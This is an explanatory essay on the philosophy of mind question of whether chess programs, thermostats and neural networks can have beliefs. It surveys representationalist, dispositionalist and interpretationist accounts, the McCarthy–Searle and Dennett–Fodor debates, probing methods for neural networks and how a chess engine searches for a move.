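# Can a chess program or other AI system have beliefs?

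## What it means to say that something believes

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the state of taking something to be so. "Anna believes that her queen is in danger" ascribes such a state to a chess player. "The program believes that its queen is in danger" seems to ascribe the same state to software. People have long talked about chess computers in this way, usually without objection. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether such talk is ever literally true of a chess program or any other AI system, largely because they disagree about what makes the sentence about Anna true.

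Some points about Anna's belief are generally agreed. Its content is that her queen is in danger. Philosophers call the belief a propositional attitude because other attitudes can have the same content (her opponent may hope that her queen is in danger). The belief can be false. For example, the bishop attacking the queen may be unable to capture it because moving would expose the bishop's own king to check. The belief guides what she does only in combination with what she wants, so a mother who has the same belief but wants to lose to her small son will leave the queen where it is. Anna can also have the belief without thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that people believe they have heads but rarely think about it.

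Now suppose the program, in the same position, makes the same move and so moves its queen to safety. What else is required for the sentence about the program to be true?

### Information, representation and belief

Possessing information is not enough for belief. A woman who inherits an encyclopedia in Hungarian, a language she cannot read, owns a great deal of information about Hungarian rivers but has no more beliefs about them than she had before. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the usual examples of information: smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. Roughly, anything that varies reliably with something else carries information about it, whether or not anything uses that information. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, information also cannot be false, so smoke from a stage machine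 does not carry the information that there is a fire.

A representation is an inner state that stands for something and that the system uses that way, and it can be wrong. Dretske's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, is a marine bacterium with tiny magnets inside it. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north tends downward, so a bacterium that follows its magnets swims down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to it. The magnets' function is to indicate where the harmless water is, and anything that has a function can fail at it. If someone holds a bar magnet the wrong way round near the bacterium, it swims up into the oxygen, even though its own magnets are working properly.

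The philosopher Harding has adapted this idea to neural networks. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's three criteria: a pattern of activity must bear information about a property, the system must use that information in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent. The paper drops the third criterion, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can still bring robust success at a particular task, so accuracy and error by themselves explain little. That may be a fair point about how to detect representations, but the criterion is harder to drop for belief, since a state that could not be false would not be a belief.

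Even a representation that can be wrong need not be a belief. While Anna works out her reply, she pictures the position three moves ahead, with her queen on the far side of the board. She represents the queen as being there but doesn't believe that it is. Dretske did not think the bacteria had full beliefs. He thought this required an integrated set of such indicators, acquired partly by learning and ready to guide behaviour, and he regarded how rich the set must be as a matter of terminology.

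### Three accounts of believing

Representationalists hold that a representation counts as a belief because of how the mind uses it. To believe that P is to have a representation with the content P that the mind can retrieve for inference and planning. In the encyclopedia's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then mentions it after watching a video about molluscs. It seems that Kai's mind had stored something that helped to cause the remark. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took the stored items to be sentences in an inner "language of thought". Others think they are more like a map, on which moving one mountain changes its distance from everything else. Fodor's best argument was that thoughts seem to have reusable parts. Anyone who can think that the bishop attacks the queen can also think that the queen attacks the bishop, as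 one would expect if the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts.

Dispositionalists explain belief without the storage. Schwitzgebel (2002) argues in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that to believe there is beer in the fridge is to fit a certain profile well enough. The profile includes behaviour (going to the fridge when one wants a beer), feelings (surprise at finding none) and further thoughts (concluding that there is beer in the house). No single item is necessary or sufficient. A stingy host, for example, may believe there is beer in the fridge and offer it to nobody. On this view, believing is rather like being hot-tempered, in that a person can match the pattern more or less closely. This suits the many cases in which a plain yes or no seems wrong. For example, if someone reads an email about a closed bridge, sets off for the bridge anyway, and remembers the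 email only on the approach road, it seems wrong to say simply that she believed, or didn't believe, the bridge was closed as she drove.

The other argument for the view is a thought experiment. Schwitzgebel's *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) describes space aliens who act, react and feel in every way as believers do, although nobody knows anything about their internal workings. It would be odd to wait until someone had examined those workings before saying that the aliens have beliefs.

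Interpretationists explain belief in terms of how an observer makes sense of a system's behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a method of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purposes, and expecting it to act on them. In chess, the method seldom identifies the exact move an opponent will make, but it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) argues that a believer is any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively, and that the system believes whatever the most predictive interpretation ascribes to it.

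Dennett spends much of the essay denying that this makes belief depend on the observer. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would miss something real if they failed to see that countless other movements would also have counted as ordering 500 shares of General Motors, with the same effect on the market. The pattern exists whether or not anyone takes the stance that reveals it.

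The reply answers the objection about subjectivity better than the objection that the view attributes beliefs to too many things. We can describe a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wanting to stay there. Dennett denies that the lectern has beliefs because this description doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict, but he accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer has them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as a believer is enough to have beliefs, from a supplemented version that adds background conditions, and notes that some pure versions might attribute beliefs to thermometers.

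### The dispute over inner structure

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who are representationalists, think it is a mistake to treat what happens inside the head as secondary. Part of their case rests on a 1956 experiment. Some people had to make a pile of the spades and clubs in a pack of cards. Others had to make a pile of the non-diamonds and non-hearts, which are the same cards, and they were much slower and made more mistakes. *Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum 2017) explains the difference by the structure of people's beliefs about their task. The slower group's belief contained negations, which take extra processing. A dispositionalist can say that this group had a disposition to be slow, but that doesn't explain where the disposition came from. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that a disposition on its own causes nothing. A fragile glass breaks only when something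 strikes it, and they argue that in the mind, activating a representation plays the role of the strike. Representations can also be true or false, and it is less clear that dispositions can.

Schwitzgebel's main counterexample, in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), is about a woman, Cynthia, who knows that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the door of her fridge. She also believes, it seems, that the fridge holds fewer than 100 bottles, fewer than 101, and so on without end. Nobody supposes that she stores each of these beliefs separately. Representationalists therefore distinguish core beliefs, which the mind stores, from tacit beliefs, which it can swiftly derive from them. But this definition of tacit belief counts too many things as beliefs. Someone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is can quickly work out that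 112 is not, but it would be strange to say that she believed this before working it out.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that whether a belief is stored or inferred is an empirical question. Other things being equal, inference takes longer than retrieval, so response times should help show which it is. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate these differences in timing from the time it takes to process the words of the question.

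Each side concedes something. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that any empirically respectable representationalism "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription", and would rather give up the intuitions. Schwitzgebel allows that a stored representation may well explain why a person has the right dispositions, in which case the disagreement is minor for ordinary human purposes. The card experiment seems to establish that the form in which people hold information affects how well they act on it, but it does not settle whether believing consists in having the information in that form or in the resulting conduct. We can often leave this question open for people, because the representation (if there is one) and the conduct occur together, but in machines one may occur without the other. An engineer can build a system that behaves as if it believed P although no part of it corresponds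 to P, or one that stores P but never uses it.

### Six tests

Asking six questions about each system makes the disagreement easier to handle. People are the standard of comparison, but they do not fully pass every test.

1. Does ascribing the belief predict behaviour? Interpretationists require this, and a pure interpretationist requires nothing else. Dispositionalists require something close to it, since behaviour is part of their profile. The ascription must yield predictions that were not available already, or the lectern passes.

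2. Is there an inner state with that content which the system uses? Only representationalists make this a condition of belief. Dennett is happy to look for such states once the intentional stance has proved its worth, but holds that nothing makes them representations except their role in regulating the behaviour.

3. Can that state be false? On every account a belief can be false. Representationalists need the inner state itself to be capable of error. For the others it is enough that the ascribed content can be, as when the best explanation of Anna's pointless retreat is that she wrongly thought the bishop could capture.

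4. Does it combine with others across many tasks? Representationalists require that a belief be available for whatever reasoning it bears on. Dispositionalists list the drawing of conclusions among the relevant dispositions, and interpretationists look for conduct that makes sense as a whole, so both want a good deal of combination too.

5. Does it change with evidence? None of the three accounts makes this its definition, though all lead one to expect it. Some philosophers add it as a separate condition: Grace Helton and Carolina Flores argue that believing entails a capacity to update one's beliefs rationally.

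6. Does anything matter to the system, or feel like anything for it? Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism counts feelings as part of the profile. Most theories, as *AI Wellbeing* observes, posit no necessary connection between belief and consciousness, although critics of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, have demanded one. Mattering is a wider requirement than feeling, because all three accounts have beliefs guide action together with desires. How thin a desire may be is another question.

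People do not always base their beliefs on evidence. In a 1959 experiment by the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, people spent a dull session turning knobs and then agreed to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Those paid $1 for the lie later said they liked the task more than those paid $20 did. In Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's interpretation, a dollar was too little to justify lying, so the people who received it changed their belief about the task and no longer had to think of themselves as liars. A machine that sometimes revises its states for bad reasons would be like people in this respect.

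### Looking inside a neural network

In a conventional program, one can look for the inner state of the second test by reading the code. Most current AI systems are neural networks, and nobody wrote down what their parts stand for. A neural network is a large calculation arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes the total on after a simple further step. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. After that the weights normally stay fixed, and they hold what the network has learned. Activations are the temporary numbers that the units compute for one particular input. To check whether the activations carry some fact, researchers train a probe, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021) defines as a separate classifier that predicts a property from the network's internal activity. They run the network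 on many inputs for which they already know the fact, record the activations *h* at some layer, and fit a small model to them, often just a weighted sum *w·h + b*. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations carry the information, but the network may not use it, because the probe may have picked up a by-product that no later layer draws on. Chalmers makes the same criticism in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he says that probing relies on information rather than use. Researchers test for use with an intervention. They alter the activations in mid-calculation, for instance by adding a multiple of some direction *v*, so that *h* becomes *h + αv*, and see whether the output changes as it should if the network now represented the fact differently.

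The two methods can give opposite results for the same network. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a twelve-layer image network to count black shapes, from one to ten, until it made no errors. The network divides the picture into patches, keeps a set of activations for each patch, and gathers its answer in one further set, the summary. Huang and Chang transplanted the activations for one shape in a two-shape picture into the network while it processed a picture containing only that shape. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from one to two, although probes could read the count only poorly from those activations. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the shapes' patches with over 90 per cent accuracy, but transplanting those activations did not change the answer. Probes could also read the count from the summary well before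 the summary had any influence on the answer.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split among the features that probes use. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on often flipped the model's output, while removing features that only the probe relied on disrupted the probe's reading but did not change the model's behaviour.

Interventions have weaknesses of their own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of such methods, that changing the activations may affect several features at once, or produce the expected output by a route that does not correspond to any clean mechanism in the network. A direction that works on one set of inputs may also fail on another. A successful intervention is therefore good evidence that a state influences what the network does, but weaker evidence that the state has exactly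 the content the researcher attributes to it.

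## A thermostat said to have three beliefs

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that even a thermostat can have beliefs. The philosopher John Searle once asked him which beliefs his own thermostat had. According to Searle, McCarthy said it had three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was just right (quoted in Futility Closet, *Hot Air*, 2024). Searle called this his favourite example of exaggerated claims about computers. McCarthy meant the claim seriously, although he admitted making it partly to provoke. He had set out his reasons in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy 1979).

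He begins by separating whether ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate from whether it is useful. The ascription is legitimate, in his terms, when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He thinks ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but hardly useful, since anyone can understand the device without doing so. Ascribing beliefs is most useful for systems whose structure we know very little about.

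### Beliefs in a program we can read

Suppose we have the complete listing of a program. In principle we can work out everything it will do by simulating it together with its surroundings, and we never need the word "belief". McCarthy gives six reasons for using the word anyway:

- The listing doesn't tell us what state the program is in right now, and a belief may be the easiest way to express what we can find out about that.
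- A simulation may be a billion times too slow, or we may know too little about the surroundings to run one.
- Talk of beliefs may yield general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations could establish.
- The beliefs may be easier to understand than the code.
- They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, so a programmer can diagnose a fault as a false belief and only then look for the code responsible.
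- The difference between two programs may be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

His example is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. A user complains that the system won't run his program. Perhaps it believes that he has just had his turn, or that he has used up his quota. Someone who knows little about how the system works can often test these guesses.

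All six reasons depend on limits to what we can find out or calculate, as McCarthy acknowledges. A critic could object that he has shown only that the word "belief" is useful. McCarthy replies that many good concepts have a definite meaning only within a rough theory. For example, two ski instructors disagree about why a pupil fell. One says he would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, and the other says he had his weight on the wrong ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that it was the knees. They didn't have to imagine an entire world exactly like ours except for the pupil's knees, because they shared a theory of skiing in which knees and weight are separate variables, so that one can change while the other stays fixed.

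McCarthy also gives a schematic version, in which a theory sets *u* equal to *f(x, y, z)*, with *f(1, 1, 1) = 3* and *f(2, 1, 1) = 5*. If *x*, *y* and *z* are all 1, then "if *x* were 2, *u* would be 5" is true in the theory, even though in the real world changing *x* might also have changed *y*. "Believes" belongs to a rough theory of this kind, in which agents do what they believe will achieve their goals. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (McCarthy 1979), he complains of a "Socratic inquisition" that demands a test for belief that works in every possible state of the world and treats the concept as meaningless when nobody can supply one.

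McCarthy writes *B(s, p)* to mean that a particular machine, when in state *s*, believes the sentence *p*. The sentence is in our language, and the machine need not contain it in any form. Since anyone could make up a silly *B*, he adds a second predicate, *β(W, M, B)*, which is true when *B* is a good account of belief for machine *M* in world *W*. Under a good *B*, the machine believes some obvious consequences of its other beliefs. Its beliefs should change for sensible reasons, such as new observations, and should mostly be consistent. They should also make its behaviour look fairly rational, given its goals. If two accounts explain the same behaviour, the one that ascribes fewer beliefs is better, so a stone, which does nothing, has none. A machine in state *s* believes *p* if *B(s, p)* is true for every reasonably good *B*.

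### What the device does

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. In older wall thermostats, a strip of two metals bends as it warms, because one metal expands more than the other, and this opens or closes an electrical contact. McCarthy's *B* assigns the thermostat one of three sentences as its belief ("The room is too cold", "The room is too hot", "The room is OK") and the goal that the room should be OK. It assigns no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or the thermostat's own beliefs. McCarthy sees no need to say that the thermostat understands the concept of "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

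Judged by the six tests, the thermostat has an inner state that it uses, because the bend in its strip varies with the temperature and controls the furnace. Ascribing beliefs to it helps some people predict what it will do, but not others. McCarthy (1983) quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warned that a control placed on a radiator would "think" the whole room was hot and leave the bed too cold. That warning is useful to a customer who doesn't know how the control works, but an engineer learns nothing from it.

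It is unclear whether the blanket control shows that such a device can be wrong, because the control has correctly registered its own temperature. It has made a mistake only if its state is supposed to be about the room, and it is about the room only because the makers designed it to be. Its function comes from people, whereas the function of Dretske's bacterium comes from biology. Anyone who accepts functions that come from people can say that the control passes the test of being able to misrepresent.

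The thermostat does worse on combining beliefs. Its three states don't lead to further conclusions, whereas a father who thinks the room is too cold may also conclude that the baby needs another blanket. Its state does change with the temperature, but it can't discount a misleading reading. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, the household wondered which thermostat had a false belief, but none did. A valve had stuck, and nothing in the system registered that the command to shut off the hot water had failed. They worked around the fault by switching everything off until the house cooled and then letting both floors warm up together. The heating system could physically have done the same, but it had no way of working out that it should. As for whether anything matters to the thermostat, it has a goal only in the sense that McCarthy ascribes one to it, and there is no reason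 to think a cold room feels like anything to it.

### Searle's objection

Searle rejects McCarthy's claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the paper that introduced his Chinese room argument. He argues that if "that hunk of metal on the wall" had real beliefs, they would have content and conditions under which they were true. They could also be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. Searle thinks the thermostat isn't a candidate. The study of the mind, he says, starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that says otherwise is false.

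Searle admits he asserts this without argument, and McCarthy could answer that a good theory sometimes overturns what everyone took for granted. Searle's stronger point is that a science of the mind should tell us how minds differ from thermostats and livers. If thermostats have beliefs, "the mind is everywhere" and the science has failed. The difference also can't depend on how someone chooses to look at a system, because then anyone could decide that hurricanes have minds and people don't. Searle also explains why we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Our tools serve our purposes, so we naturally extend our mental vocabulary to them.

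McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (McCarthy 1980) that he had never meant to ascribe beliefs to all machinery, and that ascribing them is useful only where it is the best way to express what someone knows about a system. Suppose we tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child understands this explanation at once, and the explanation is correct. McCarthy compares thermostats to 0 and 1. Nobody needs numbers to deal with an empty set or a single object, but it would be a mistake to leave 0 and 1 out of the number system.

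This deals with the charge that the mind is everywhere. Searle, not McCarthy, brought in telephones and light switches, and McCarthy thought it hard to ascribe beliefs even to cars, which are more complicated than thermostats. But the reply leaves the worry about the observer largely unanswered, because the best way to describe the thermostat depends on whether the listener is a child or a heating engineer. McCarthy can fall back on legitimacy, which doesn't depend on who is asking, but then his criteria must pick out one set of beliefs rather than several. To argue that they can, he appeals to codebreaking. We can't prove that our solution to a cipher is the only one, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. McCarthy (1986) puts the threshold for a simple substitution cipher at around twenty letters. By that standard the thermostat is like a very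 short message, because the state in which it turns on the heat fits "the room is too cold", "this strip is cold" and "the furnace should be on" equally well.

### Bennett's unity condition

Dennett was also willing to apply his intentional stance to thermostats. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who counts himself in Dennett's camp, thinks this is a mistake. To prevent it, he proposes a rule that he calls the unity condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett 1993). Under this rule, we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when doing so groups together episodes that no simpler, mechanical description groups together.

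Some sea creatures might wave their tentacles and draw them to their mouths whenever they detect a certain chemical in the water. That rule covers every case without our having to say that the creatures want food and think there is some nearby. Another animal might find food sometimes by smell and sometimes by sound, and get it by running, swimming or climbing. Neither the stimuli nor the movements have anything physical in common. They belong together because, in circumstances like these, each movement would be likely to get the animal food. An observer who has noticed this can predict that the animal will "go after that rabbit somehow", perhaps even by digging, which nobody has yet seen it do. Bennett thinks we are entitled to such a prediction because evolution or learning has given the animal many different ways of getting food.

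A thermostat detects and responds to cold in only one way. Suppose a room gets cold on Monday because someone has left a window open, on Tuesday because of a hard frost, and on Wednesday because the radiator is leaking. Each time, the thermostat's metal strip cools to a degree below the setting and the contact closes. This describes what the thermostat does on all three days, and saying that it thinks the room is too cold adds nothing. A woman who lives in the house feels a draught on Monday and shuts the window. On Tuesday she sees ice on the glass and lights a fire, and on Wednesday she finds a puddle under the radiator and rings the plumber. It is hard to see what her actions have in common without supposing that she thought the room was cold, or soon would be, and wanted it warm.

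McCarthy points out that thermostats measure temperature in many different ways, while the beliefs we ascribe to them stay the same. That is true, but the description "turns on the heat when it registers a temperature below the setting" also stays the same, and it doesn't mention beliefs. His point therefore doesn't seem to refute Bennett's condition. The condition concerns only how complex and varied a system's behaviour is, so it doesn't rule out machines as such. McCarthy imagined a better heating system that would check whether its commands had worked, report failures and adapt to them. Such a system would come closer to meeting the condition.

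The variety Bennett asks for also helps show when a system has made a mistake. An animal that snaps at flies might occasionally swallow a fly-sized piece of bark. It may have thought the bark was a fly, or it may simply eat anything small and dark. If it also catches flies in other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, it was after flies and the bark was a mistake. A thermostat does nothing else in response to warmth that could show whether it was mistaken about the candle.

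### Beliefs for any computation

In *Towards formalizing universality*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests several ways to say what an arbitrary computation believes. He needs them to define what it would take for a question-answering system to be better informed than any simpler computation, so that people could expect the computation not to trick it. We can put questions to a computation and take its answers as its beliefs. We can assume that it is trying to achieve something and ask which beliefs would make sense of its choices, so that a chess program may turn out to believe that Black wins a certain line. Or we can ask what its output depends on. If a program returns 1 for the number 113327, and would have returned 0 had that number been composite, then it "knows" that 113327 is prime. Christiano isn't sure that this last method can be made precise, and it is hard to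 say what would have happened if a prime number had not been prime. He allows any reasonable method, by which he means roughly that the interpretation must not do the hard work itself.

In the comments, one reader asked for a simple algorithm that could meaningfully be said to have a belief. Another suggested that quicksort, a standard sorting routine, believes that 5 is less than 6. The first reader then asked whether a program that adds two numbers has a belief about the rules of addition, and whether a program that converts image files has one about which format is better. Christiano answered that he wasn't assuming any fact of the matter about what a system believes. One could even say, he wrote, that the adding program has beliefs about which operations will please God. This doesn't harm his definition, because a better-informed system can easily compete with beliefs that somebody has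 made up. Beliefs are harder to compete with when the computation does something to make them accurate. He wants a system that does better than a computation on any reasonable account of the computation's beliefs, so he doesn't need to know which account, if any, is right.

Another commenter objected that Christiano was "prescribing" beliefs rather than ascribing them, since nobody can work out a system's beliefs from its outputs without first assuming how rational it is. If the sorting routine puts 6 before 5, it may want ascending order and wrongly believe that 6 is less than 5, or it may want descending order and have made no mistake. Its output is the same either way. If a shop assistant put the £6 jars before the £5 jars, we could watch her give change to find out whether she thought 6 was less than 5.

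## A conventional chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early"

A chess program has far more behaviour to interpret than a thermostat or a sorting routine. When a bishop attacks its queen, the program may retreat the queen, block with a knight, capture the bishop, or ignore the threat and attack the enemy king. Saying that the program "thinks its queen is in danger" groups these responses, much as Bennett's unity condition requires. Because people wrote the program line by line, we can also look inside it for whatever corresponds to the thought.

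### How the program chooses a move

The program first needs a record of the position. A common method uses one 64-bit number for each kind of piece of each colour, with one bit (a 0 or a 1) for every square. In the number for White's queens, a 1 in the place for d1 means a white queen stands on d1. Twelve such numbers cover all the pieces. The program also records whose turn it is, which castling moves remain available, and whether a pawn has just moved two squares in a way that lets an enemy pawn take it in passing.

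To list White's moves, the program goes through White's pieces one by one. For a knight on g1, it looks up a precomputed number with 1s in the bits for e2, f3 and h3, then removes any square that another white piece occupies. Bishops, rooks and queens can't jump, so for them the program must also find the first piece in each direction. Finally, it drops every move that would leave White's king in check.

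An evaluation function then gives the position a score, usually measured in pawns, with positive scores favouring White. A traditional one adds 9 for a white queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and subtracts the same amounts for Black's pieces. It also adds or subtracts smaller amounts for features such as a well-sheltered king or pawns that protect each other.

The score describes a position as it stands, so the program also has to look ahead. It does this with a search tree, the branching set of possible continuations. Suppose Black's bishop attacks White's queen, and the program, playing White, has three moves to compare. Black has three replies to each, and the evaluation function scores the positions that result:

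| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen retreats | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Queen takes a pawn | −8.0 | not examined | not examined | −8.0 or worse |
| Knight blocks the bishop | +0.6 | +0.4 | +1.1 | +0.4 |

The method, called minimax, assumes that Black will choose whatever is worst for White. Each move is therefore worth the lowest number in its row, and the program plays the move worth the most, which here is blocking with the knight.

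Alpha-beta pruning caused the two gaps in the table. By the time the program reaches the pawn capture, it already has a move worth +0.2. This figure is alpha, the best result that White can count on so far. (Beta is the corresponding figure for Black.) The first Black reply that the program checks takes the queen, which leaves White eight pawns down. The other two replies can't raise the value of White's move, since Black doesn't have to play them, so the program can skip them and still get the right answer. Pruning skips far more in a bigger tree. If each side always has 35 moves and the program looks two moves ahead for each side, the full tree ends in about 1.5 million positions. With pruning, a program that happened to try the best moves first would need to score only about 2,450 of them.

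Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so the program keeps a table of positions it has already examined. Each entry contains a number computed from the position, which serves as its label. It also contains the score, whether that score is exact or only an upper or lower limit, the depth of the search that produced it, and the best move found.

Stockfish, one of the strongest programs in the world, still works in roughly this way, though many refinements make it search promising lines more deeply than others. But since 2024 it has had no hand-written evaluation function. A small neural network supplies the score, and when a piece moves, the program adjusts the sums in the network's first layer instead of recalculating them all.

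### Predicting the program

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways an opponent might try to predict a chess computer. From the physical stance, she would trace the electrical effects of her own move through the circuits. This would work in principle, but people take the physical stance towards a computer only when it has broken down for some simple reason, such as a missing plug. From the design stance, she would assume every part does its job and follow the program's instructions herself. Anyone can do that with a pencil for the little tree above, but it is hopeless for a real search. Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict this way.

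She can still take the intentional stance and predict the machine's move by asking which move would be best, given the goal of checkmate, the rules, and the information the machine has. That information may include facts about her. If she thinks the machine has registered her weakness for exchanging knights for bishops, she may expect a different move from it. Dennett remarks that if she refuses to treat the machine this way, she will have to accept being checkmated.

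Dennett thinks it is misguided to keep wondering whether the computer "really" has beliefs. He defines an intentional system as anything whose behavior we can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, so calling the computer an intentional system leaves open whether it has beliefs. We could call what we ascribe "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and would make exactly the same predictions. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he was less cautious and held that being predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer.

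He is right that someone playing the machine doesn't need an answer, but her success tells her very little about the machine. Someone who takes the intentional stance in its purest form predicts that any strong program will find the best move, whatever is inside it. Dennett accepts this point. If he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, he would expect more than nine hundred to answer thirty-five, and he would expect the same of any Martians he could talk to. He says such predictions neither confirm nor disconfirm any particular account of how a system works. To learn about one program in particular, we would have to ascribe to it a belief that a perfect player would not have.

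### The queen

Dennett gave an example of such a belief in a review of Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*, which he later reprinted as "A Cure for the Common Code?". In a passage quoted in *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986), Dennett recalls the designer of a chess program complaining about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the rival program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The habit emerged from other things the program did. Dennett saw no reason to expect beliefs to correspond more directly to inner processes in people.

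He doesn't explain where the habit came from, but it is easy to invent a program that has it. Suppose the evaluation function counts material in the usual way and then adds

0.1 × (*W* − *B*),

where *W* is the number of moves open to White's knights, bishops, rooks and queen, and *B* is the same for Black. The idea is sensible, since pieces with many moves are usually well placed. To keep the arithmetic short, let the program look only one move ahead. Each side has begun by advancing the pawn in front of its king two squares, and it is White's turn. For each of the moves below, *B* is 14 and material is level, so *W* decides the score:

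| White's second move | *W* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Queen to f3 or g4 | 24 | +1.0 |
| Queen to h5 | 23 | +0.9 |
| Queen's pawn to d4 | 22 | +0.8 |
| Knight to c3, or bishop to c4 | 18 | +0.4 |
| Knight to f3 | 14 | 0 |

The queen has four moves from its home square and fifteen from f3. No other piece gains as much by coming out, so the program brings out its queen on the second move. The most common choice among strong players, knight to f3, scores nothing because the knight blocks the queen. If the program moves its queen to g4, Black can attack it by bringing a knight to f6, and White must then move the queen again while Black's other pieces come into play. A deeper search would keep the queen off squares where Black can win it, but the program would still add the bonus at the end of every line of play, so it would still tend to bring the queen out early.

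This code contains a count of moves and the figure 0.1. It calculates the bonus the same way for a queen as for a knight, and the formula has no term for how early in the game it is.

Cummins shows that quite different mechanisms could produce the same habit. One of his imagined programs considers its least valuable pieces first, to hold the queen back, and turns to a more valuable piece only if it has found no good move with the others. But its evaluation function rewards aggression, and the less valuable pieces can do little that is aggressive in the opening, so the program rates none of their moves highly and gets to the queen much too soon. Another program has weak tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins says that in this case getting the queen out is really the opponent's goal.

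The program with weak tactics might keep its queen at home against a beginner who didn't know how to draw it out. The one with the mobility bonus would keep its queen at home whenever the squares in front were so crowded that the queen would have fewer moves after coming out. "It thinks it should get its queen out early" predicts neither exception. "It thinks pieces are better the more moves they have" does better for the mobility program, and Dennett favours whichever interpretation predicts most. But that description is also much closer to something a programmer actually wrote.

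### Fodor's reply

Fodor (1987) answered Dennett in *The Persistence of the Attitudes*, the first chapter of his book *Psychosemantics*. There he explains his view that people think in an inner language. A symbol in that language counts as a belief if it plays the causal role that beliefs play or, in Fodor's shorthand, if it is in the person's "belief box". Thinking is a series of such symbols, each causing the next. When someone thinks "It's going to rain, so I'll go indoors", a symbol meaning that it will rain causes one meaning that she will go indoors. Fodor thinks computers have shown how this is possible. A computer responds only to the shapes of its symbols, but a programmer can make it change those symbols in ways that fit their meanings.

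The program looks like a counterexample because it seems to believe that it should get its queen out early, yet to have no symbol for that belief. Fodor rejects two easy replies. The first is that the program holds the belief only potentially, as people potentially believe theorems whose proofs they would accept. He rejects this because Dennett's program acts on the principle in every game. The second is that the program contains symbols for the more detailed rules that produce the habit. It often does, but it need not, because an engineer could build the same rules into the wiring.

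Some rules have to be built in. Lewis Carroll made the point in a dialogue in which a Tortoise accepts *A* and "if *A* then *B*", but won't accept *B* until Achilles writes down a further premise, that if both of those are true then so is *B*. The Tortoise then asks for another premise linking all of these to *B*, and so on for ever. At some point a reasoner must go from premises to conclusion without a further premise. Fodor compares a computer whose operating principles existed only as written symbols to a blackboard with the principles written on it, since the computer would do nothing when switched on.

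Fodor therefore limits his claim to states that take part in a mental process. His motto is "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". If a thought occurs as a step in the program's operations and helps to cause the next step, the program must contain a symbol with that content. A rule that governs how one step leads to another need not appear in any symbol. In Dennett's example, the thought "better get the queen out early" never occurs as a step, but the program does compute with the positions on the board, so it has to represent those explicitly. Fodor assumes only for the sake of argument that a chess machine has thoughts.

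The standard reply to Dennett, according to Aydede's *Language of Thought Hypothesis*, is that the data must be explicit but the rules for handling them need not be. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, objects that Fodor has hedged the claim that ascriptions of belief pick out inner symbols until it allows any exception. Fodor replies that science often treats everyday words this way. Chemists identify water with H₂O even though the water in the Charles River contains many other substances, and nobody thinks this refutes the identification. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, instead compares beliefs as Fodor describes them to Mendel's genes. Biologists learned a great deal by treating genes as straightforward items spelled out in DNA, even if the molecular details eventually show that, strictly speaking, there are no such items. Fodor's account of beliefs might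 be a similarly fruitful oversimplification.

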